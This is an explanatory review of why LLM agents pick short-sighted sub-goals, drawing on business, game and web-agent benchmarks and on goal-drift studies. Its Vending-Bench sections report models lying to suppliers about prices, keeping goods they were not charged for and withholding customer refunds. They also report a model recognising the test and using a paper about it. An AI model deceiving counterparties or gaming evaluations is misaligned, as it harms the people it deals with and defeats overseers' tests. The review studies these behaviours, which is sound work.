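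The researchers call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success. GPT-5.4 wrote to the scratchpad 10.6 times per 100 turns, Opus 5.6 times and GLM-5 2.7 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to it 4.6 times per 100 turns but averaged only $103,000 and went bankrupt in two of its three runs. The other models wrote to it less than once per 100 turns.

Note-taking may be a sign of a capable model more than a cause of its success. The three best models also took three to four times as many actions as the three worst, and He and colleagues did not test what happens when a strong model loses its scratchpad or a weak model gets a strong model's notes. They did vary how many turns of history the harness kept. Three of the four models they tried did best with 30 turns, and GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds more than doubled. GPT-5.4 did best with 20, and each of the four did worse with a history longer than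 its best length. If forgetting were the main problem, a longer history should have kept helping.

The agents could also look up each client's record of successes and failures at any time with a single command. An agent that kept falling for the same trap therefore either didn't check the record or didn't draw the conclusion from it. In two thirds of the runs, the notes never listed a client to avoid.

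Some agents wrote down the right strategy and then did not follow it, similar to the knowing-doing gap in the bandit experiments. In one run, Sonnet worked out a correct formula for whether its staff could finish a job on time, and made a rule to take one task at a time. On the next turn it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them. Over the whole run it averaged about seven tasks at once, and 41 per cent of its failed tasks would have succeeded if the whole staff had worked on them. Grok 4.20 wrote that it had one month's money left, then took a contract from a client whose jobs it had always failed. Even Opus once accepted work from a client on its own blacklist.

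The scratchpad containing Sonnet's rule was in its prompt when it broke the rule, so forgetting doesn't explain the failure. Chen and colleagues distinguish the amount of text a model can read at once from a system's ability to keep information for later, and Sonnet had enough of both here. But the harness's prompt also instructed agents to run several tasks at once when possible, and to accept a second task before advancing the clock. Sonnet broke its own rule while following these instructions, so this is a less clear case of failing to act on knowledge than it first appears.

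### When a stage of the plan becomes the goal

A Factorio agent may start crafting by hand because it needs iron plates for its first drill, and then never stop. Researchers call a gradual departure from the original goal "goal drift". *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., AIES 2025) studied it in a stock-trading simulation. The agent manages a fund with a stated goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each stock offers either low emissions or high profit, so the agent can't pursue both.

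The researchers tried to induce drift in two ways. In some runs they pressured the agent with emails from unhappy investors and news of more successful rivals, but never directly ordered it to change its goal. In others they told it to pursue profit first, for example until the fund was worth $5 billion, as a step towards the environmental goal. It then had to notice that it had reached the threshold, return to cutting emissions and sell the stocks it had bought for profit.

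They measured drift through action by comparing the agent's investments with those from a baseline run without pressure or a temporary goal:

drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal in the baseline − the same share in the test run

If the agent put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60 per cent in the test, its drift score was 0.2. Negative scores counted as zero. A separate score for drift through inaction measured how much more of the agent's final portfolio, compared with the baseline, remained in stocks it should have sold.

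Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. When the prompt simply stated the goal, pressure produced drift of 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal and 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal. Emphatic instructions to ignore everything else greatly reduced the drift. They didn't prevent it when the agent had to switch goals, and the agent drifted more the longer it had pursued the temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, but after 64 steps with added pressure it failed to sell most of its old stocks. The agents were generally worse at undoing old investments than at choosing new ones.

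When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, the agents drifted much less in nearly every case, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. Clearing the history while leaving the portfolio intact also stopped drift from growing with the length of the phase. The agents may therefore have been continuing the behaviour recorded in their histories. This would be close to self-conditioning, except that the earlier actions were correct when the agents took them. In a third test, the researchers filled the history with nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most also tended to copy these. Most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, and they treat this test as only suggestive.

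Later models resist the original pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-235B. Drift returned when these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently went back to the stated goal. In a longer test where the goal changed, several models recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the stocks they already held.

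Some of this was a misunderstanding of the instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully once the prompt made clear that its existing stocks were part of the budget. Most models also recovered in a second simulation, where they decided the order of patients in an emergency room. An agent with a clear goal and its own history may therefore drift very little, but a harness that passes work from a weaker model to a stronger one could also pass on the drift.

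### What goes wrong first

The most direct evidence against this view comes from identifying the first mistake in each agent run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. The agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first decision in each run that was wrong given the evidence the agent had and that led away from any solution.

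Agents recovered from their first mistake in only 30.5 per cent of runs, and in 38.5 per cent they never noticed it. After a wrong step, the next was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. This is consistent with one error causing the next, although a difficult stretch of a task would also produce several mistakes in a row. Recovery depended heavily on feedback. Software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed them, while terminal agents tended to notice a problem but stay stuck.

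Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them resulted from earlier mistakes. The errors that started failures were mainly in reasoning and planning. Simply counting errors therefore overstates the role of execution. However, Rahman and colleagues used a language model to sort the mistakes, and it agreed only moderately with a second model about which were original (0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The categories also overlap. An agent that wrongly believes it has already built a power line has made a reasoning error, but it has also lost track of the state, which Sinha and colleagues would call a failure of execution.

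*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* describes a case without that ambiguity. Every move in its network of linked facts has exactly the expected result, so an agent's mistakes must come from choosing moves badly, not from carrying them out badly. Agents that judged one step at a time still went wrong early and rarely recovered. Agents that explicitly compared what would follow from each step recovered much more consistently, wherever they made their first error.

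### Does an unreliable agent have reason to think small?

Better execution does not make up for a poor sub-goal. Gemini 2's sub-goal in Factorio was to make wooden chests, so more reliable execution would only have produced more chests.

Someone who blames execution can reply that reliability affects which objective is best, since an agent that expects to fail later is right to prefer gains it can collect now. In the earlier example of crafting and machine-building, the build needed a chance of success just above 1 per cent to be worth attempting in a 5,000-step run, and above 50 per cent in a 200-step run. If one mistake ruins the 100-step build, the agent must get each step right about 95.5 per cent of the time in the longer run and 99.3 per cent in the shorter one. Even a fairly unreliable agent should therefore attempt the build in the longer run.

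The reply is stronger if a slip can also wreck the finished machine. Suppose every step carries the same chance h of such a slip, the agent discovers a failed build only at step 100, and it starts again after each loss. A build succeeds with probability q = (1 − h)¹⁰⁰, and a finished machine yields 30 units a step for about 1/h steps, so the average output over a long run is

30(q/h) / (100 + q/h) units a step

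The alternative to crafting yields about 27 units at 99.9 per cent accuracy but only about 8 at 99 per cent, compared with 10 from crafting. The two are equal at about 99.15 per cent accuracy. An agent with 99 per cent accuracy would therefore be right to craft for the whole run, and would look short-sighted only to someone who overestimated its accuracy.

This shows when caution would be rational, but it explains an agent's behaviour only if the agent knows how unreliable it is and chooses accordingly. Sonnet seems not to have done this in YC-Bench, where it took on far more work than its own formula allowed. One could test the explanation directly by promising a Factorio agent that a dependable program will build and maintain whatever it designs. If the agent still made chests, it would not be choosing them out of fear of failure.

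## The view that the weakness is disappearing as models improve

The fourth view holds that short-sighted sub-goals were a fault of the weak models that Hopkins and colleagues tested in early 2025, and that stronger models no longer have this fault or soon won't. This could be true whether agents keep choosing small projects because of poor foresight, poor objectives or poor execution.

Some of the evidence on planning and goal drift fits this view. In 2024, o1-preview solved fewer than a quarter of the larger Blocksworld problems, but by 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro was solving more planning problems than the best planning program. Pressure that pulled 2024 models away from their investment goals had almost no effect on later models. If models now plan further ahead and keep to their goals, their choice of sub-goals should have improved too.

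Better models could still have a guided–unguided gap. Suppose an old model scores 20 with a target and 5 without one, and its successor scores 90 and 40. The successor is better in both settings, but the gap has grown from 15 points to 50, even though the ratio has fallen from 4 to 2.25. Rising scores in a score-only setting therefore show that models are getting better at working without a target, but not that a target matters less. Showing that would require testing models on the same task in both settings, and nobody appears to have repeated the Factorio comparison with 2026 models.

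### Long tasks with a set target

The best-known sign of improvement is METR's time horizon, which has grown quickly from one generation of models to the next. But each of METR's tasks has a defined outcome that METR can score. A longer time horizon therefore shows that a model can finish longer jobs that somebody else has specified, but it doesn't show what the model would do with a loose instruction.

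Vals AI's *Time Horizon Index* (2026) covers a much longer job. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, gives an agent 120 hours to run a space programme in Kerbal Space Program, a game about building and flying rockets. The agent attempts 30 missions in a fixed order. The first is to land on a moon called the Mun. The second is to start again, land there and bring the crew member home. The agent then attempts the same two missions for each of 13 other moons and planets. The last two missions are to capture an asteroid and to take one crew member on a grand tour.

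For each flight, the agent writes a file listing the rocket's parts and a Python program to fly it. A separate program, which the agent can't alter, checks the flight data and assigns the score. Each completed mission is worth a thirtieth of the total, with partial credit for steps such as entering orbit around the target.

As of 7 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 91.33 per cent, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 90.50 per cent. Opus 5.5 completed 27 missions and part of the 28th. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May, had scored 11.83 per cent, the equivalent of three and a half missions. That comparison may be a little unfair, because Opus 4.8 ran before Vals AI fixed a time limit that could interrupt the game's fast-forward function. But Claude Opus 5, which Vals AI reran after the fix, scored only 18.83 per cent.

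Each score comes from a single campaign, so the difference of a quarter of a mission between the top two models could easily be luck. Luck is much less likely to explain the 22-mission difference between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5.

Vals AI estimates that a person would need 90 to 120 hours for the first 28 missions, but nobody has played that exact sequence. The lower figure combines a recorded 50-hour run, in which a player landed at every destination and flew home, with 40 hours for the separate landings the test requires. The upper figure replaces the recorded run with 80 hours, taken from a survey of players. Early missions are much quicker than late ones, and on the lower estimate the first 10 per cent of the score takes less than five of the 91 hours.

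The best agents clearly did a lot of planning within missions. A trip to a distant planet may need separate landers, tankers, refuelling in orbit and several coordinated launches. An agent could also do work that would help with later missions, because its designs, code and notes carried over. For example, a good autopilot written for the Mun could save time on every later flight.

But Vals AI supplied the missions one after another, so the agent never had to choose a destination or decide when to stop improving one rocket and move on to another kind of project. Vals AI also reset the game before each scored mission, so the agent couldn't build a fuel depot, the closest equivalent to a factory in Factorio, and use it in later missions. The results are strong evidence that models can plan far ahead and carry out a long plan, but much weaker evidence about whether they can choose objectives.

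### How progress slows over twelve hours

An agent that makes useful investments should keep benefiting from them later in a run. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's AI research group Seed, tracks this on 134 tasks that include repairing large programs, proving theorems, preparing professional documents and playing games. Each agent worked for 12 hours per task, in three separate runs. It could test its work freely and submit it to a hidden judge that returned scores or comments. The table gives the average of the best score so far, out of 100.

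| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Opus 4.8 earned 39 points in the first two hours and about 12 in the next ten. GPT-5.4 needed the full 12 hours to reach the score that Opus 4.8 had after two. ByteDance Seed found that all five averages closely follow the same kind of curve:

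S(t) = M / (1 + (τ/t)ᵝ)

Here t is the time spent, M is the score at which the curve levels off, τ is the time the agent takes to reach half of M, and β controls how sharply the score rises. If τ is one hour and β is 1, the agent reaches half of M in one hour, 80 per cent in four hours and 90 per cent in nine.

The researchers explain the curve by treating a task as a network of parts that the agent gradually unlocks. Parts it has solved help it with neighbouring ones, so progress speeds up as the solved share x grows. But fewer parts remain, so progress also slows as 1 − x shrinks. They assume that each further level of difficulty multiplies the searching needed, so progress depends on the logarithm of time. Together these assumptions give dx/d(ln t) = βx(1 − x), and solving that equation with x = S/M produces the curve.

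A flattening curve doesn't prove that agents are short-sighted, because even an agent with perfect foresight would slow down once it had made the easy improvements. If agents spent much of their early effort on preparation, we might expect slow progress at first and larger gains later. The averages don't show this pattern, but individual runs often had long plateaus and sudden jumps that disappear in an average, so some agents may have worked this way.

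A comparison on 17 of the tasks gives better evidence that early work helped later. Opus 4.8 either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six fresh two-hour attempts, of which the researchers kept the best result. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, and the best of the fresh attempts averaged 36.1. The agent therefore benefited from its accumulated work and feedback in a way that extra attempts alone didn't match. However, it may not have chosen its early work because it would help later.

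Newer models also learn faster. ByteDance Seed measured how much each model improved in two hours on 18 tasks where models made similarly poor first attempts. Among the leading models, this gain doubled about every three months. It rose roughly eightfold in the 221 days between the releases of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Later models also improved their best score with a larger share of their submissions, so the gain didn't come only from submitting more often.

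This is probably the clearest evidence of a trend that supports the view, but a two-hour limit rewards early gains. An agent that spent those two hours on groundwork for the next ten hours would seem to learn slowly.

The judge could also help the agent choose sub-goals. In one task, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves. The judge scored each part separately, and the agent's reconstruction of the source's motion scored lowest. The agent concentrated on that part and made its largest improvement of the run. A Factorio agent gets no comparable report on its factory, so it has to find the bottleneck by inspecting the machines.

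### A year with a vending machine

Running a business for profit, like building the largest possible factory, has no natural end point. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested this with a simulated vending machine. The agent ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. Each task was simple, but a run used more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most of their runs.

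Every model also had runs that collapsed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops, from which they rarely recovered. The collapses had no clear connection to when the model's context window filled up, so Petersson suggests that memory limits weren't the cause. These early failures look more like poor execution than poor objectives.

Andon Labs, which created the test, now runs a harder version called *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for suppliers, bargains with them by email and moves the goods from storage to the vending machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance, averaged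 over five runs.

This is a score-only setting, but it gives the agent more guidance than open-play did in Factorio. The prompt specifies which business to run and recommends buying popular products from wholesalers. It also states that only the bank balance after a year counts, so the agent knows how long an investment has to pay off. The harness includes tools for notes and reminders.

Scores have risen a great deal. OpenAI's models went from $7,524 with GPT-5.5 to $9,619 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $15,515 with GPT-6 Astra. xAI's went from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7. Andon Labs reports that the best score has grown by about $822 a month. Its trend line includes only models that set a record at release, so a new model that does worse than its predecessor doesn't affect it.

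A later result also fits the upward trend. Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from November about Andon Labs' results.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. The best model earns roughly a quarter of that. If the record kept growing by $822 a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000. That figure is an estimate, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

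### Newer models that earned less

Anthropic's models haven't improved steadily on this test. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937, up from $8,018 for Opus 4.6. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent more than $9,000 on a supplier's "membership". It often left the vending machine mostly empty, and it accepted prices about twice those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

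Opus 4.8 also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and built up a dozen overlapping sets of notes. In YC-Bench, a start-up simulation, the models that took notes most often tended to do well, but Opus 4.8 shows that an agent can write at length about its strategy and still run a business badly.

Part of the problem may have been too much reasoning. Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens at the "Max" reasoning setting as at the lower "High" setting, and the harness compressed the agent's history more than twice as often. The High setting produced much better results, though still worse than Opus 4.7's. Andon Labs suspects that the agent remembered more at this setting because its history was compressed less often. A result from ByteDance Seed is compatible with this explanation. Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a context window of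 a million tokens than with one of 200,000, even though it could keep files and notes in both cases.

The explanation doesn't extend to the next release. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 stayed well below Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting. Opus 5 then reached $11,182, slightly more than Opus 4.7, but in September Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put Opus 5.5 at $9,235 and Fable 5.1 at only $5,422. (This post gives six runs per model, where the leaderboard gives five.)

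The $1,947 drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could be chance, since it is smaller than the margin of ±$2,094 that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5 alone. The results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 are harder to dismiss, although Fable belongs to a separate line of models from Opus.

In November, 新智元 reported a partial recovery for Fable 5.2, which earned $9,628 and came twelfth. The model identified the task as a test and recalled that a paper about the test described how the simulated customers respond to prices. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model treated this as a possible trap. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40 per cent more for the same goods. Andon Labs reportedly thinks this caution explains only part of the low score.

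Buying in small batches looks like a short-sighted sub-goal because it saves cash now but makes every later sale less profitable. But an agent with good reason to expect its suppliers to cheat may also be right to limit its possible losses on any one order. The test does include dishonest suppliers, so Fable 5.2's suspicion was partly justified.

### Better investment or sharper bargaining?

A higher balance would support the view more strongly if the extra money came from better long-term choices. The agent can make some investments, such as tying up cash in a large order to get a lower price, or spending time to find a second supplier before the first one fails. But the business is one machine, and once the agent can keep it full of cheap, popular goods, spending more on it has few obvious benefits. In Factorio, by contrast, a factory can keep growing, and each new drill can help build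 the next.

According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and to get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. Steady tool use mostly requires reliable execution. Getting good prices can involve some foresight, but a model could also bargain well by handling one email at a time, without planning ahead.

Purchase prices alone can change the result a great deal. Suppose two agents each start with $500, sell the same 10,000 items in a year at $2.00 each, and pay a total of $730 in daily fees. If one buys its stock at $1.20 an item and the other at $0.60, the first finishes with $7,770 and the second with $13,770. A price gap of that size is realistic, since Opus 4.7 negotiated prices about half of what Opus 4.8 paid.

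Some of the bargaining was also dishonest. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it actually had. In another run, it claimed to be paying $1.00 per soda when it was paying $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, also lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Andon Labs says GPT-6 Astra, which earned more than either model, never lied, so dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score.

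Withholding refunds is another way to save money without planning ahead. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a competitive version of the test, in which several agents run machines at the same location. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six of these runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying $655.

The failures are also hard to sort into poor investment and poor judgement of people. When Opus 4.8 bought its $9,000 membership, it paid a large sum early in the hope of a later benefit, as an investing agent should be willing to do. Its mistake was trusting the seller. Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat less resistant than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions meant to take control of it. A dishonest sales offer is different, but both exploit an agent's trust in what it reads.

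### The same models with and without a mission list

The view is well supported for tasks where someone else sets the target. In the Kerbal test, models went from completing a few missions to completing nearly all of them within months. The evidence from score-only tests is more limited and less consistent, and the difference is clearest in models evaluated on both tests.

| Model | Kerbal score | Vending-Bench 2 balance |
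|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.33% | $9,235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.50% | $15,515 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63.33% | $5,422 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.83% | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18.83% | $11,182 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.33% | $7,524 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.33% | $3,887 |
| Grok 4.6 | 5.83% | $9,047 |

OpenAI's models improved on both tests with each release. But from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the Kerbal score rose nearly fivefold while the average balance fell. Grok 4.6 completed the equivalent of fewer than two Kerbal missions but earned about $3,600 more than Fable 5.1, which completed 19. Across all eight models, the two rankings correlate at about 0.45, which is too weak to rule out chance with so few models.

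Success with a supplied list of missions is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will run a business without one. The missing list may not explain the difference, though, because the two tests also require different skills. The Kerbal test requires engineering and programming, while the vending machine test requires bargaining and wariness of strangers, so Fable 5.1 could be excellent at choosing objectives and still lose money by paying too much for soda.

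The two scales also can't show which ability is improving faster. GPT-6 Astra's Kerbal score is nearly four times GPT-5.6 Sol's and its balance is only 61 per cent higher, but nobody knows how much better an agent's decisions have to be to earn another $1,000 or land on one more moon.

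## Does supplying the sub-goals close the gap?

To isolate the effect of a supplied mission list, an experiment would have to change only how much help the agent gets on the same task. If the agent does nearly as well as possible with good sub-goals, its main problem was choosing them. If it still does badly, it also has trouble working out the steps or carrying them out.

Researchers have experimented with giving agents sub-goals since 2023. This usually helped, sometimes a great deal, but the agents still failed many of their tasks. Most of the agents also had a fixed goal, so the experiments are better evidence about dividing up a goal than about choosing one.

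### Adding one kind of help at a time

A fair test would use the same model, world, starting state and number of steps throughout, unlike the Factorio experiment. The experimenter would first let the agent work unaided and then add three kinds of help:

- Sub-goals: an expert tells the agent what to achieve next, such as "start making steel", and leaves the method to the agent.
- Steps: a planning program works out the exact actions for whatever sub-goal the agent is pursuing.
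- Execution: a dependable program carries out those actions without mistakes.

Supplied sub-goals can help even if they are no better than the agent's own, because the list stays in the prompt and reminds the agent what it was doing. An experimenter could test for this by supplying a list the agent wrote in an earlier run. If that list helped as much as the expert's, the agent needed a reminder more than better sub-goals. The expert also has to decide how much detail to include, since a very detailed list of sub-goals is already a plan.

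A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because poor execution can hide a poor choice of sub-goal. For example, an agent that can't line up two machines won't benefit from being told to make steel, even if its own choice, to make chests, was poor.

The test could also show whether the weakness is disappearing. If each new model gained less from supplied sub-goals even though it still had room to improve, models would probably be getting better at choosing their own.

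### Dividing up the missing points

Suppose an agent scores 20 out of 100 on a task unaided. It scores 50 when given sub-goals, 70 when also given the steps, and 100 when its execution is also perfect. The 80 missing points seem to divide into 30 for poor choice of sub-goals, 20 for poor planning of the steps, and 30 for poor execution.

But these shares depend on the order in which the experimenter adds the help. Perfect execution might be worth only 10 points if it comes first, because the agent would just make wooden chests more reliably. Calculating the shares properly requires a score for every combination:

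| Help supplied | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Sub-goals | 50 |
| Steps | 25 |
| Execution | 30 |
| Sub-goals and steps | 70 |
| Sub-goals and execution | 75 |
| Steps and execution | 40 |
| All three | 100 |

An experimenter who adds execution first, then steps, then sub-goals will conclude that the agent lost 60 points by choosing sub-goals poorly, twice as many as before. The agent is the same, but good sub-goals raise its score more when it can achieve them.

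One solution is to average each kind of help over all the possible orders. The result is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(S + i) − v(S)]

Here S is the help already in place when the experimenter adds i, and v is the agent's score. In the last row below, the experimenter instead starts with full help and removes one kind at a time.

| Method | Sub-goals | Steps | Execution | Total |
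|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add sub-goals, then steps, then execution | 30 | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| Add execution, then steps, then sub-goals | 60 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Average over all six orders | 45 | 15 | 20 | 80 |
| Take each away from full help | 60 | 25 | 30 | 115 |

The last method's results add up to 115 points when only 80 were missing, so they can't be shares of the shortfall. Many published experiments still use this method because it takes far fewer runs than testing every combination.

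*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports a test of all 32 combinations of five harness components on a model with 8 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the Shapley value, or average contribution to the score, was 17.7 percentage points for tools and −2.9 for planning. Planning did more harm on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where its value was −5.7. The model solved 43 per cent of those problems with tools, reasoning and reflection, but only 24 per cent when the harness also had memory and planning. The tasks were short and the model was small, and prompting a model to plan doesn't guarantee a good plan.

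Shapley values also can't measure the effect of something that no component does. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) divides an agent into modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. The planning module breaks an instruction into subtasks. If the instruction already contains the objective, none of the four modules' values measures how well the agent would have chosen its own.

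### Voyager: a model that proposes its own tasks

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment with the game Minecraft, varied the source of the sub-goals and kept most of the agent the same. Minecraft has no set ending, and players typically gather wood, make simple tools, and use those to get the materials for better ones. The researchers built the agent on an early version of GPT-4 and gave it the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible. They scored it mainly on how many kinds of item it obtained, so this is close to a score-only setting.

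The harness prompted GPT-4 for one task at a time. The prompt listed the agent's possessions, surroundings, health and position, along with the tasks it had completed or failed, and called for a next task that wasn't too hard. The researchers call this an automatic curriculum. GPT-4 then wrote a program to do the task and revised the program if it failed. A second instance of GPT-4 checked whether the agent had succeeded. If so, the harness saved the program in a library for later use. After four unsuccessful rounds, the harness prompted GPT-4 for a different task.

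Voyager found 63 kinds of item in 160 rounds of prompting. When the researchers replaced the curriculum with one that picked tasks at random from 101 items Voyager had obtained before, that number fell by 93 per cent, which would leave only four or five. The model, the game and the method of writing programs were the same, so the choice of tasks must have caused the drop.

This shows that bad sub-goals can ruin an otherwise capable agent, but it doesn't show how well GPT-4 chose sub-goals by human standards. Some of the drop may also reflect poor planning. An agent could start with "Get a diamond sword" if it could work back from the sword to wood and stone and had time to collect them. The researchers attribute the drop to some tasks being too difficult out of order, which suggests that the agent couldn't work out the missing steps.

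A hand-written curriculum also did worse than the automatic one. The researchers point out that it took expertise to write and ignored the agent's current situation. But it was also designed for a different goal. It had only ten tasks, from mining three logs to mining one diamond, so an agent that followed it perfectly would obtain about a dozen kinds of item, plus whatever it picked up along the way. A fair comparison would need an expert-written curriculum for collecting as many kinds of item as possible.

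Other parts of the harness mattered nearly as much. The agent found 73 per cent fewer items without the second instance's checks, and about 82 per cent fewer when the older GPT-3.5 wrote the programs while GPT-4 still chose the tasks. These losses and the 93 per cent loss from random tasks add up to 248 per cent, so they can't be separate shares of Voyager's success, and each part must have contributed much more with the others in place.

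The researchers also gave Voyager four set targets in a new world: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. GPT-4 divided each target into sub-goals for Voyager and for AutoGPT, an earlier general-purpose agent. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and AutoGPT in none. Even without its library of programs, Voyager succeeded 11 times.

Since GPT-4 wrote the sub-goals for both agents, most of that difference probably came from execution. AutoGPT treated a sub-goal as complete whenever its program ran without an error message, even if the program had not done the job. An agent that makes this mistake can move on to iron tools before it has any stone, and it will then fail even if its list of sub-goals is perfect.

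### A separate planner and executor

A later experiment on web tasks, *PLAN-AND-ACT* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the fair test because it varied the planner and the executor separately. It used one copy of Llama 3.3 70B as the planner and another as the executor. Given a request to follow the top contributor to a software project, the planner might write two steps: open the list of contributors, then follow the one at the top. The executor would turn those steps into clicks and typing. The experiment used WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites that include a shop, a map and a discussion forum.

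The researchers trained the planner partly on plans that another model had reconstructed from successful runs, which kept the plans consistent with what the websites allowed. They then added 15,000 artificial examples, a third of them aimed at tasks the system often failed. The table shows the share of tasks that each combination completed.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
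| None | 9.85% | 36.97% |
| Untrained | 14.21% | 23.63% |
| Trained, one plan at the start | 29.63% | 43.63% |
| Trained, new plan after every action | 44.24% | 53.94% |

The best combination had a completion rate about 44 percentage points higher than the agent with no planner and no training. The trained planner accounts for 34 of those points (78 per cent) if we add it first, but only 17 (38 per cent) if we train the executor first, which averages to 58 per cent. In the invented case, each kind of help made the others more valuable, but here their benefits overlap, perhaps because a trained executor can already navigate the websites.

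These shares are approximate because the "trained executor" isn't the same in every row. The researchers trained it to go straight from the user's request to actions when there was no planner, and to follow a plan in the other rows.

Much of the planner's contribution also came from revising plans rather than planning ahead. Rewriting the plan after every action added about 15 points to the success rate with the untrained executor and 10 with the trained one. A new plan can include information the agent has just found, such as the top contributor's name, so it also serves as memory. When both the planner and the executor reasoned step by step before answering, the success rate rose again, to 57.58 per cent.

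The untrained planner reduced the trained executor's success rate from 37 to 24 per cent. Erdogan and colleagues explain that the planner didn't know these websites, so its plans confused the executor. Sub-goals from a poor planner can therefore be worse than none. But the planner may have lacked knowledge of the sites rather than foresight, and training supplied both that knowledge and practice at planning.

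### Milestones that the model writes and checks

In March 2026, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (a different Wang from Voyager's) tested supplied sub-goals on the same 165 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided each task into four milestones, using the request, a screenshot of the starting page and a few examples. For a request to find an invoice's grand total, the milestones were to open the invoices section, search for the invoice, open it and identify the total.

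At each step, the agent reviewed its history, marked the milestones it had reached and decided which to pursue next. Gemini's success rate rose from 23.0 to 32.1 per cent, or from 38 tasks to 53, without further training. It got stuck midway in about 40 per cent of runs, down from about 48, but stopped with a wrong answer slightly more often.

Gemini both wrote the milestones and carried out the tasks, so the examples were its only outside advice on what to do. It could already write useful sub-goals, but it did better when the harness prompted it for them and kept checking them. The separate planner in the Anthropic engineer's harness produced a similar gain. In such cases, the model falls short partly because it doesn't use an ability it has.

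Longer reasoning may also explain some of the gain. When the researchers fixed the amount of reasoning per step, success rose from about 24 per cent with 256 tokens to 32.5 per cent with 8,192, then fell to about 26 per cent with 16,384. Testing a plain agent with the same amount of reasoning would show how much the milestones themselves contributed.

Even with milestones, Gemini failed two thirds of the tasks, so poor decomposition can't have been the only problem.

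### Training with milestone rewards

Wang and colleagues also used milestones to train a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, whose success rate rose from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent. They call the training method MiRA. Most of the improvement came before the model received any milestone rewards:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Imitating demonstrations | 30.9% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning without milestone rewards | about 35% |
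| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with milestone rewards | 43.0% |

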